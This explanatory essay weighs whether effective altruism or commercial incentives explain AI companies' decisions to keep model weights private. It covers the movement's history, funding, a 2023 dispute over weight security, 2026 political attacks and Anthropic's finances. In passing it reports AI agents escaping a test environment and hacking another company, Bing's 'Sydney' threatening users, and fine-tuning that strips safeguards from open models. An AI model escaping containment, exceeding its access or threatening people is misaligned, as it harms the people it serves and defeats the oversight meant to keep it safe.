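# Has effective altruism shaped AI development? Telling a movement's influence from commercial incentives

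## Effective altruism, AI companies and the release of models

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and working time. Preventing a catastrophe from artificial intelligence is one of its main causes, and over the past decade people from the movement have founded, funded, staffed and sat on the boards of companies that build the most advanced AI. Observers disagree about whether this changed what the companies did. The disagreement is easiest to see when a company trains a powerful model, sells access to it instead of releasing it for download, and explains that releasing it would be dangerous. That explanation may reflect convictions that the movement spread among the company's founders and staff, but it may also be a respectable way to justify what any firm with a valuable product would do.

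The question has become political. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that several Trump administration officials attacked the movement by name in September 2026; Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the armed forces into submission. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president, says organisations with ties to the movement are part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that lobbies for tougher regulation, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026). These critics assume that the movement has real power over AI, which is the point at issue.

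### The movement and its turn to AI

Effective altruism grew out of an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972. Most people agree that they should save a drowning child even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so they should also accept larger sacrifices to save lives abroad. A profile by the news agency AFP, published in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard in October 2026, describes what followed. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011.

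Effective altruists compare ways of doing good. The movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, puts the cost of saving a child's life with insecticide-treated bednets at about $5,500, while governments in rich countries typically spend more than $1 million to save one life. The same money saves some 180 times as many lives where people are poorest. To choose between whole causes, members ask how large a problem is, how neglected it is, and how much extra effort would help. These criteria don't refer to poverty, and members took up AI as a cause by applying them.

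Karnofsky set out the reasoning in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written in May 2016 for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder with links to the movement. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna had set up the funder, which has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would, within twenty years, bring a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought the consequences would mostly be good, but that misuse or an accident could cause a global catastrophe. Even after discounting heavily for uncertainty, he ranked the cause above the others he had examined because of the stakes. He also considered the field neglected, since few researchers worked on the risks. His longest-standing doubt was whether anyone could do useful work so early, but conversations about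 open technical problems had largely changed his mind. He conceded that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good, for instance by provoking premature regulation.

This is an argument from expected value, which multiplies a modest probability by an enormous outcome. It relies on judgement in a way that counting bednets does not. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, report that many of the movement's organisations shifted their focus from global poverty to AI risk, and that critics saw this as a lapse from the original commitment to rationality into speculation about the future. The movement's philosophers had meanwhile developed longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermism strengthens the argument, since extinction would also prevent all later generations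 from existing, but someone who expects disaster within ten years hardly needs it.

Surveys show that ordinary members of the movement have shifted toward AI. In 2015, global health and poverty was clearly their top cause. By 2024, *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) found that 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty, though the two causes had equal average ratings. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among less engaged respondents. The sample was about 1,850 people who chose to answer. But Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development has for years received much more money than AI.

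### Rationalists and the AI-safety community

Outsiders often confuse effective altruism with rationalism, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Rationalists care most about reasoning well, which for them means weighing evidence and attaching probabilities to beliefs, whereas effective altruists start by asking where help does the most good. The two groups overlap heavily and both give high priority to preventing human extinction, but each includes many people who do not belong to the other.

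The AI-safety community consists of people who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Some came to this work through effective altruism, some through rationalism, and some through neither. Usage of the term varies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, begin with a broader definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, and argue that it fits poorly with how people in the field talk. Researchers who study present harms, such as biased or unaccountable systems, mostly work under the name of AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. They also describe effective altruism as a heavy influence on the safety side, but this is a historical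 judgement that cannot be tested with their co-authorship data.

The movement's reach is hard to measure because nobody keeps a list of members. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of effective altruism, but AFP calls him a key figure in the movement's early days. Karnofsky, his former roommate and now his brother-in-law, works at Anthropic. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the movement's own forum, describes large numbers of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Counting only self-declared members would miss some people the movement shaped, and adding their friends and relatives would include some it never persuaded.

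### Model weights and the ways to release them

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts, at great expense, until the model performs well. The finished weights contain what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new material to change its behaviour. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes an open-weight release, in which anyone may download the weights, from open source in the traditional sense, which would include the training data and code. Outsiders can alter a model without the data and code, but they need them to rebuild it from scratch.

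Between publishing everything and publishing nothing, a company has several options.

| Option | What the public gets | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication of weights, code and training data | The means to run, alter, inspect and, with enough computing power, rebuild the model | Its technical secrets and its control over use; possible privacy or copyright claims over the data |
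| Open-weight release | The model itself, to run and alter without permission | Much of its power to charge, since other firms can host copies; any chance of recalling the model |
| Staged release | A smaller or limited version now, and a larger one later if checks find no serious harm | Time and publicity, and perhaps its lead if a rival publishes first |
| Paid access | Use of the model on the company's servers and terms | Servers, staff to police misuse, and the goodwill of researchers who want to look inside |
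| Access for selected organisations | No direct use; perhaps some benefit from what those organisations do with it | Sales to everyone else |
| No release | At most a research paper | All sales of the model, though staff can still use it |

The safety argument against open weights depends on the fact that nobody can take them back after release. Copies spread at once, and users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it at little cost. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident. Licences offer little protection: Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. By July 2025, Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse, but they warned against treating this as evidence of safety while capabilities were rising so fast. Anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously therefore has a non-commercial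 reason to withhold weights.

A company that cared only about revenue would find the same arrangement attractive. With the weights on its own servers, it can charge for each use, correct faults, monitor what customers do and cut some of them off. Most of these powers serve both safety and income, so keeping a model private is weak evidence of a company's motive. Selling access also does not keep a model's abilities entirely out of rivals' hands. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with its model Claude and obtain training data for their own models.

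The benefit to a company of withholding weights also depends on how good the free alternatives are. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. DeepSeek then narrowed the gap in early 2025. As the gap shrinks, withholding weights earns a company less. It also does less to prevent misuse, because a person with bad intentions can download something nearly as capable. The commercial and safety reasons for withholding weights therefore tend to weaken together, which makes them hard to tell apart.

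### Four companies

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Elon Musk, who had long called AI a threat to humanity, helped create it as a safeguard, with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and others. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm to raise capital.

Google DeepMind descends from DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023.

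Seven former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in January 2021. They feared that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose. A trust with no claim on the company's profits elects a majority of the board.

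Meta, the owner of Facebook, is a natural comparison for the other three because it develops AI but did not grow out of worries about it. It opened an AI research laboratory in 2013 and has published the weights of its Llama models since 2023. It has one accidental link to the movement through Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook but left in 2008, five years before the laboratory opened.

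### Timeline, 2015 to 2026

- December 2015: Musk, Altman and others found OpenAI.
- May 2016: Open Philanthropy makes the risks of advanced AI a major priority.
- March 2017: Open Philanthropy announces a grant to OpenAI.
- February 2019: OpenAI holds back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse; it publishes the weights in stages and finishes in November.
- June 2020: OpenAI starts to offer paid access to GPT-3, whose weights it keeps.
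- January 2021: The Amodeis and their colleagues found Anthropic.
- November 2022: The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent champion of effective altruism and an early investor in Anthropic. OpenAI releases ChatGPT at the end of the month.
- March 2023: Anthropic releases Claude.
- July 2023: Meta publishes the weights of Llama 2 and permits most commercial use.
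- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes the weights of its R1 model.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos and limits it to selected organisations.
- September 2026: Amodei publishes an essay in favour of slowing AI development, and Trump administration officials attack effective altruism.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange, after an offering that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion.

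Anthropic's stock market listing strengthened its commercial incentives. At the offering price, the seven founders' combined holding of about 10% was worth nearly $150 billion, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). People who joined out of concern about catastrophe when the company was small now own part of a very large business, and outside shareholders will expect a return.

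### Three views of the movement's role

On the influence view, the movement's ideas, people and money changed how companies acted. On the incentives view, profit, competition and reputation explain the same actions, and the movement's language only accompanies them. On the acceleration view, the movement's main effect was to speed up AI development. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a similar charge in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), blaming the movement's ideology for a race to build harmful systems.

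## The case that effective altruism drove what the companies did

Most people who hold the influence view describe a similar sequence of events. Writers in and around the movement described the danger that an AI more capable than its makers could escape their control. Donors paid for researchers and institutes to study it. Careers advisers told able graduates that few jobs could do more good than working on the problem. Some of those graduates joined AI companies, where they wrote the policies on who may use a model and who may hold its weights.

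Each step is a claim about cause and effect. It takes more to establish one than evidence that the people involved knew each other.

| Link | What its holders would have to show | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Writers define the danger | Company leaders took the idea from these writers, or would have ignored it without them | Leaders and writers use the same arguments |
| Funders pay for a field | The money created research and jobs that nobody else would have paid for | A grant to someone who already did the work |
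| Careers advice sends people into companies | People took the jobs because of the advice, and wanted different things from the staff a company would otherwise have hired | Employees attend the movement's events |
| Those people write release policies | They made or changed a decision that colleagues without their beliefs would have made differently | A believer holds a senior post at a company that keeps its weights |

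The final link matters most because the view sets out to explain release decisions. A company could employ hundreds of people whom the movement had recruited, listen to them, and still do whatever earned the most money. The movement could also influence a company more directly if believers founded it and set its policies themselves. The Economist described this route in an October 2026 leader, which the Hindustan Times republished as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. According to the leader, adherents helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they thought that people who understood the dangers should control the technology, and to a degree they now do.

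### Disagreement about what the influence did

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who now writes against longtermism, think the influence was real and harmful. They blame the movement for the race to build AI and say that talk of a hypothetical catastrophe drew attention away from people AI already harms. In *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?*, Torres (2026) described the movement as "taking over the world".

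In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch develop the complaint about attention in more detail. They object that expected-value reasoning lets even a 1% chance of extinction outweigh any present wrong, including human rights violations. They add that this way of thinking suits AI companies. If AI stays under control, the companies have lost nothing by worrying, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, a company can point to its safety research and avoid answering for the harm its products do now.

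Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, goes further, arguing that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they already wanted to build. Both arguments support the influence view less than they first appear to, because if the movement's ideas threaten nobody's income, a company can adopt them and carry on as before. The critics may well be right that these ideas changed what foundations funded and what legislators discussed, but that doesn't show that the ideas changed what companies released.

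In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao writes that many members of what she calls OpenAI's "Safety clan" were early adherents of effective altruism. According to Hao, Dario Amodei took the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation very seriously, so he saw Sam Altman's lack of openness about a deal with Microsoft as a danger to humanity, where others might have seen a chief executive's usual manoeuvring. He and his allies left and founded Anthropic. An opposing camp, which wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, later formed in reaction to effective altruism, and people in the industry came to call the two sides Doomers and Boomers.

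Hao argues that both sides were "preaching from the same bible". Each treated artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the range of human abilities, as nearly inevitable, and each claimed the moral authority to control its development. A company whose rival factions agree on this has little reason to release its model weights, whichever faction wins. This influence is subtler than a safety researcher blocking a release, and harder to test, because people who expect to own the most valuable product in history also have a financial reason to want control of it.

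Some people in the movement claim the influence as an achievement. In an AFP conference report carried by Khaleej Times, Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, said effective altruism is now large enough to be "really influencing the world". Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the same conference, said that without the people who pioneered work on AI safety, nobody would take the issue very seriously today. Unlike Hoeijmakers, Brandes makes a counterfactual claim, but it is probably too strong. Peter Singer, who has no wish to belittle the movement, notes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that Alan Turing warned in the 1950s that machines might supplant their makers.

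### The 2023 dispute over securing weights

In December 2023 the technology news site VentureBeat reported on why AI companies feared the theft of their model weights. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told the site that protecting Claude's weights was his first priority, because a thief who got the file would have "the entire neural network". Sella Nevo, who had co-written a report on the subject for the think tank RAND, thought it plausible that within two years models would matter to national security, for instance because someone might use one to help develop a biological weapon. A recent White House executive order had also required developers of powerful models to report how they protected their weights.

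The next day Politico reported that RAND researchers had been key influences on that order, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. In a second article, VentureBeat's reporter conceded that the first had missed part of the story. The RAND report's five authors all had strong ties to effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy had helped pay for their work. One of them, RAND's chief executive Jason Matheny, also sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Clinton had spoken at a security forum that the movement funded, and he ran a book club for information-security staff who considered themselves aligned with it.

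Nevo replied that this was unsurprising because effective altruists were, until recently, one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience of the field had probably dealt with them. He said that neither he nor his research centre had been directly involved in the executive order or known about it. The order's provisions on weights restated voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House months before the RAND report came out.

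If his dates are right, the report cannot have led to the rule. But Politico's claim was about RAND's researchers, and two of them, Matheny and Jeff Alstott, had worked in the Biden White House before they joined RAND in 2022. Their careers gave them an opportunity to shape policy on weights. Only drafts, minutes or witnesses could show whether they used it.

In January 2024 VentureBeat interviewed competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, said he did not consider such models an existential threat. Cohere still guarded its model weights because of the business risk if others obtained them. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, said his firm kept its weights secret to protect trade secrets. He doubted that weights were the "key enabler of bad actors", and thought outsiders could see both thoughtful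 attention to responsible use and "less grounded fear-mongering" in effective altruism. Frosst was harsher about the movement, saying he distrusted any worldview that makes accumulating a personal fortune morally righteous.

Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, thought it wrong to assume that purely cynical business calculations drove the push to secure model weights, though he also complained that effective altruists paid too little attention to how the ordinary use of AI affects society. Frosst and Shoham had shown that a company can secure its weights without fearing a catastrophe, but this doesn't establish why Anthropic did so. Its head of security gave a different reason, and had been giving it to audiences who shared his concerns.

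The dispute also concerned the theft of model weights, which is a narrower matter than whether to release them. A company has to protect its weights from thieves only if it has already decided not to publish them, and any firm would protect a file that cost so much to make. Even if effective altruists had written all of the government's security rules, this would not explain why OpenAI and Anthropic kept their weights private.

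### The political attacks of 2026

The attacks of September 2026 followed a series of warnings from inside the industry. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) reports that in the same month more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their employers down. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were playing with people's lives. La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* reports that his post drew more than 100 million views. A few days later Amodei published his essay in favour of slowing AI development.

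The Pentagon responded on X with a picture of President Trump saluting, overlaid with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Above the picture, it promised that the United States would "continue to be AI DOMINANT!" Singer writes that he first took the post for satire. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, traces the post to an account in the name of the department's chief technology officer. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

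*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. An internal White House memo obtained by Axios portrayed them as a cult-like fringe and accused them of putting "shrimp over families", a jibe at the attention some of them pay to animal suffering. Sympathetic businesspeople and media joined in. Pirate Wires, which covers technology and politics, said the movement "asks americans to care less about america". Pirate Wires also expected stock market listings to free well over $100 billion that AI company employees and founders had pledged to philanthropy, much of it for causes popular among effective altruists.

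Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism in posts on X, translated in ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). He wrote that the old vanguard claimed special knowledge of where history was going, as the new one does of humanity's probable future, and that both conclude an enlightened few must restrain everyone else for their own good. The Economist also brings up Lenin, in a leader in the Hindustan Times. It admires effective altruists' respect for evidence and thinks they have a point about the risks, but it worries that many of those in Silicon Valley trust only themselves with the technology.

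The administration's attacks on effective altruism are weak evidence of the movement's influence, though the leader treats them as a sign of it. Nolan and Forlini report a simpler motive, which is that opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it becomes law. Officials with that aim would choose a small, wealthy and eccentric target whether or not it had ever influenced what a company did. The anxiety does extend far beyond the movement. In a Politico poll they cite, 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

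Administration officials also object to things other than release policy, namely calls for a slowdown and, in their contract dispute with Anthropic, limits on military use. They also disagree with the movement's critics on the left. Müller and Spielkamp think the movement's ideas leave company profits untouched, whereas the White House fears they will stifle the industry. Both complaints could be true if they concern different periods or companies, but not if they concern the same decision.

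### Which links hold

Some good evidence supports the first link. Hao lists terms that spread from the AI-safety community to the wider industry, such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Another, "hardware overhang", appeared in OpenAI's research road map for 2021. It means spare computing power that could let AI improve abruptly once someone finds a better method. The use of the community's vocabulary in a planning document is better evidence than social contact with its members, because it shows that the ideas had reached the document in which the company set its priorities. It does not show that OpenAI would have lacked the concern without the community. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Department of Defense, told VentureBeat that American officials had been working on AI long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking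 circles".

The movement's funding is the best-documented part of the case. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a reported $30 million in 2017. Hao cites estimates that funding for AI-safety research connected with the movement passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Müller and Spielkamp put Open Philanthropy's total for such research at $336 million. Plausibly, few others would have paid for it at the time. Müller and Spielkamp mention two alternative sources, but OpenAI's own grants for research on superhuman AI date from 2023 and a British government programme from 2025. So the claim that the movement built the AI-safety field early on looks sound, though Hao notes that the leap in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3 also drew in money and people.

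Online forums also urged effective altruists to work at the major AI laboratories, especially those that seemed to need watchdogs. Hao names OpenAI and DeepMind among these. The movement's careers service, 80,000 Hours, told readers that securing the most advanced AI systems might be among the most valuable work they could do. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, a hostile investigation by a student magazine, describes paid organisers who recruit undergraduates and a supply of jobs for those who convert. But it reports prominent graduates going to non-profits, government safety bodies and a group that campaigns against OpenAI, and none going to an AI company.

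Nobody has measured how many of the people who joined the laboratories would have done so without the movement's influence. Engineers who already believed that AI would transform the world had a reason to apply, and so did anyone who wanted a high salary. Selection, in which people choose a company because of what they already believe, looks much the same from outside as a movement changing the company.

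The claim that staff with ties to effective altruism shaped release policies rests mostly on association. Clinton is the clearest case in the 2023 dispute. He had open ties to the movement and worked on the security of model weights, but his job was to protect weights that Anthropic had already decided not to release. Neither VentureBeat nor Hao's chapter identifies a model that a company would have released if an effective altruist hadn't blocked it.

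The founding of Anthropic comes closest to showing that belief shaped what a company did. On Hao's account, a belief about catastrophe helped cause a costly and public break with OpenAI, and the people who held that belief then had the authority to set a company's policies. Amodei denies belonging to the movement, which weakens the claim that effective altruism in particular was responsible, but Hao's evidence that he and his co-founders acted on a fear of catastrophe holds whether or not he belonged. They also had a product to sell, and founders without that fear might have kept their model's weights private too.

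## The case that commercial incentives explain the same decisions

A company that has spent billions of dollars on a product does not usually give it away. People who hold the incentives view think this is enough to explain why the leading AI companies keep their model weights private, without bringing in the founders' beliefs about catastrophe. They can accept that those beliefs are sincere, since an executive can fear a catastrophe and still make only profitable choices.

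### How secrecy pays

Training a leading model is expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. A company that sells access sets its price above the cost of running the model and uses the difference to pay for training. Once the weights are public, any firm with suitable servers can sell the same model without paying to train it. Competition among these firms pushes the price towards the running cost, and the developer can't charge much more than they do.

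Published weights also give rivals a head start. A competitor could study the model's design, train it further for a fraction of the original cost, and sell the result. It can learn from a closed model only through distillation, or training on the model's answers, as Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing. According to The Next Web (2026), Dario Amodei concedes that a company can often identify the accounts responsible only after much of the copying has happened. Still, even delaying a rival can be worth a lot of money. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, named competition as a reason for withholding technical details of GPT-4.

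The risk of lawsuits is another reason for a company to keep its model's weights private. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed for investors before its stock market listing, lists both misuse and copyright disputes over training data among its risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Models sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on. If the weights are public, an author's lawyers can search the model for such passages for as long as they like. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can add a filter after the first complaint. But it also keeps records of what its customers did, which a crime victim's lawyers could use against it, so legal risk is a less clear reason for secrecy than revenue is.

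Finally, a company that holds the only copy of a model decides what to charge for it and how long to sell it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus model by 20% in September 2026, and that OpenAI had cut the price of one flagship model to a fifth of its previous level in July. Both companies could choose when to make these cuts. They can also retire an old model and move its users to a new one. If they had published the old model, it would remain available permanently as a cheap competitor to the new one.

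### A worked example

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the sums. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The computing figure is not split between training models and running them for customers, so suppose each took half. Suppose also that Anthropic had published every model on its launch day, and that competition had then driven the price down to the running cost.

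| First half of 2026, in $ billion | Private weights | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 4.5 |
| Computing to run the models | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Computing to train them | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Left for salaries and everything else | 7.3 | −4.5 |

On these assumptions, publishing would have cost the company about $11.8 billion in six months. The cost would have been $9.6 billion if training took a quarter of the computing bill, and $14.1 billion if it took three quarters. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated before the public filing that Anthropic kept about 44% of its second-quarter revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. Applying that percentage to the half-year puts the cost of publishing at around $7 billion. Even with its actual revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million.

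These sums are probably too high, because some customers would still pay extra for a supplier they knew, though not nearly as much as they pay now. Hürriyet Daily News reports that open models handled more than half of all text in August 2026 on Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to different AI models, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money. Customers pay that premium because Claude is better than the open models, which would no longer be true if Anthropic published it.

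More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and open models now trail closed ones by only about four months on average. Most of the company's income therefore depends on a short lead, which it would lose by publishing its models at launch. Publishing them after six months would put less than a fifth of revenue directly at risk, though some customers might also choose a free older model over the new one.

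Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could easily absorb such losses. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes regardless of its sales. OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025, according to leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors discuss in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### Why a company would talk about danger

A company could keep its model weights private without mentioning catastrophe, so anyone who attributes these decisions to commercial incentives also has to explain why AI companies talk so much about the danger of their own products.

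Recruitment is one commercial reason for a company to work on safety. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reason in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that a reputation for safe development probably helps a company attract the best staff and the most customers. Few people can build a leading model, and some of them worry about what it might do, so an employer who shares that worry can offer them something besides a salary.

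Business customers want reassurance for more practical reasons. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users, and no bank wants a chatbot to threaten its customers. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei said that companies want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand and lists legal liability and lost trust among the consequences of a failure.

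Warnings also bring free publicity. A company that says its model could help criminals break into banks is telling potential customers how capable the model is. But the publicity can do harm too. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained on the podcast *All-In* that Amodei was turning the public against AI, and that this had fed opposition to data centres and made business harder for the whole industry. David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast, meanwhile repeated his charge that the warnings are a strategy for beating competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Baker and Sacks can both be right only if the warnings hurt Anthropic less than they hurt its rivals, and neither has shown that.

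If talk of AI's dangers serves a commercial purpose, it should change with the audience, and there are signs that it does. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and tried to sound like a normal company. The prospectus does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is poor evidence of anyone's convictions, because companies have to disclose risks to investors and lawyers have good reason to include the worst ones.

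### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

A company can also profit from the dangers of AI by asking for regulation. Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape the rules to benefit themselves, usually at the expense of competitors. A large company can afford lawyers and testing teams that a small one can't, so a costly rule may help the large company even though it has to pay to comply.

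The economist Bruce Yandle explained how such rules win public support. In 1976 he joined a federal council on price stability and began to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. His explanation, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), drew on American laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want them too, because the laws remove their legal competition for one day a week.

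The two groups do not want quite the same thing. As Yandle pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), a Baptist might gladly ban drinking on Sundays, but a bootlegger wants to ban only legal sales. The details of a rule are therefore the place to look for commercial influence. Yandle's favourite case was a 1977 American clean-air law that forced every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because power stations could no longer save money by buying cleaner coal from the west. Yandle thought that neither moral appeals nor campaign money could have achieved this alone.

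The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) applied Yandle's model to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, casting people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and executives who stand to gain from regulation as the bootleggers. In a podcast interview the following month, he said that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", shielded from start-ups and above all from open-source AI (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). His firm, a16z, declined to say which companies he meant. It says it built its political programme to defend new companies against this alliance of Baptists and bootleggers. Andreessen had interests of his own, since he sat on the board of Meta, which was about to publish Llama 2, and his firm invests in start-ups. On Yandle's model, he would himself be a bootlegger for lighter rules, and sincere believers in open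 source would be his Baptists.

Investors in closed companies can argue for secrecy without appealing to effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, whose firm put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, asked Marc Andreessen in March 2024 whether he would "open source the Manhattan Project", as Confino (2024) recounts in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*. Khosla was worried about China, and he opposed slowing AI down. His case suggests that closed companies would have had a respectable public reason to keep their weights private even if the movement had never existed.

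### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

Sacks made the accusation against Anthropic by name in October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI. His post on X, quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. In August 2026 he said a federal AI agency would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. Sacks also attacks the movement's organisations for lobbying, which is consistent with Yandle's model if they are the Baptists and Anthropic is the bootlegger. But he also wrote that Amodei "believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute", which concedes that Amodei has a motive other than profit.

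A week after the first attack, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that Anthropic would gain nothing by harming start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He also said the company had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control. In 2026 he said that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. He also denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

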